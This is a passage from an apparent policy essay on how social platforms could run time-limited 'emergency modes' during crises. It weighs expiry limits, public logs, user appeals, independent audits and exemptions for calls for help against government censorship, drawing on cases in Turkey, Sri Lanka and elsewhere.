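Even so, a platform may give in to a government after reaching its own conclusion, as Meta did in the UAE. Refusing can mean losing access to the whole country. A platform that gives in can at least limit the restriction to that country, say publicly that a government demanded it, and avoid marking the post as false, though these steps would not protect the author from arrest.

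Automatic expiry would have helped most in Sri Lanka and New Caledonia, where the authorities set no end date. It does much less against short restrictions. Turkey's law already has a form of expiry, since the president's decision must go to a judge within 24 hours and lapses if the judge does not rule within 48. İFÖD gives the length of six restrictions under this law. Five ended within 24 hours and the longest lasted about 42 hours, so all six could have ended before a judge had to rule.

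Involving a judge did not prevent abuse either. A judge approved slowing several platforms during a police operation at an opposition party's Istanbul headquarters in September 2025. İFÖD found that the government had not sought a judge's approval for the restriction after a bombing in November 2022. A platform's emergency mode needs a limit on restarts as well as an expiry time, or staff could cover an entire election campaign with a series of 30-minute emergencies.

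A public log makes abuses easier to discover. It should record when the emergency mode started and ended, which area and subject it covered, what it changed, how many posts it affected, and whether any official had asked for it. The platform could publish the time, area and subject immediately, and release the exact thresholds later so that hoaxers could not use them.

The platform should keep this log itself, because a government may refuse to disclose what it did. After the 2023 earthquakes, the Turkish telecoms regulator rejected a request for the decision behind the Twitter restriction. A court ruled the refusal unlawful in February 2024 and the regulator lost its appeal that November, but İFÖD reports that the regulator still has not released the documents. Outsiders disagree about which law the government used.

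A government might also forbid a platform from recording the government's requests, but independent measurement offers some protection against that. OONI could detect the slowing of Twitter without official help because volunteers had been testing their connections for weeks. Similarly, researchers who already run test accounts could look for sudden changes in a ranked feed.

Platforms can address the complaint that reduced reach is hidden by notifying users and letting them appeal. İFÖD explains that when Turkey slows a service, pages load without their content and users blame their phones or the network. Under an emergency mode, the platform should tell anyone whose post is affected that it is not recommending the post outside a certain area, that this is not a finding that the post is false, and when the restriction will end. It can send the same message to everyone who posted the claim,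 so one successful appeal can help them all.

The appeal has to be fast to be useful. Investigators found Li's reprimand improper in March 2020, after his death. If nobody answers an appeal within ten minutes, the platform could lift the restriction for a small group of distant users and watch for independent reports. That would help honest eyewitnesses, but also hoaxers. People who fear arrest are unlikely to appeal. After a strike on a Saudi petrochemical plant, one worker deleted his photographs of the damage almost immediately.

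Outside auditors can check whether a neutral rule had a one-sided effect. If the mode held back 40 percent of fast-rising posts that criticised the authorities and 10 percent of those that praised them, auditors would have a reason to investigate. The difference would not prove bias, because critical posts may contain more claims of danger. They would need to compare posts that made similar claims, spread at similar speeds and differed mainly in whom they blamed.

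An audit happens after the event, so it can't restore a warning in time for the people who needed it. The auditors also need to be independent of both the government and the platform. Even Meta's Oversight Board depends on funding from the company it reviews, and Just Security mentions reports that Meta has considered ending that funding by 2028.

### What neutral brakes would also slow

The opposite objection is that an emergency mode could silence the same people a censor would, without anyone intending it. A post from the Turkish earthquake zone might have read "nobody has come to our street and people are alive under the building". It makes an unchecked claim of immediate danger and criticises the government. If it spread quickly, a rule based on speed and distance would stop the system from recommending it to people far away, some of whom might have had the vehicles or equipment to help.

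The earlier dam example assumed that distant people gain almost nothing from a true warning. That assumption is wrong for a call for help, which can be worth showing to distant people even if it is probably false. The platform should therefore not apply the distance limit to posts that ask for help at a particular place. Hoaxers could exploit this exemption to send rescuers to an empty building, so staff would still have to watch for calls that nearby residents contradict.

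Holding back warnings until they are confirmed also works poorly for slow-moving dangers. Scientists identified the new coronavirus on 7 January 2020, eight days after Li's message. A platform that had held back similar warnings until then would have deprived people of eight days in which they could have taken precautions. For an outbreak, a prompt before sharing and a label listing what doctors do and do not yet know would do less damage than a cap.

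Neutral limits on how fast posts spread also leave official accounts with an advantage. A ministry has millions of followers and easy access to television, while an unknown eyewitness depends on strangers seeing her post. Giving official statements a fixed place at the top of the feed would widen the gap. In Turkey, that place might have gone to the government's disinformation bulletin. When the government is a party to the dispute, a platform should be able to fill that place with reports from rescue charities, engineers or local journalists.

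Where people risk prison for posting real footage of an attack, a platform should probably rely on labels from independent sources instead of holding back unconfirmed reports. More false alarms would then reach people, and some could do serious harm. In Sri Lanka, a year before the Easter bombings, Buddhist hardliners used inflammatory posts to stir up religious violence that killed three people.
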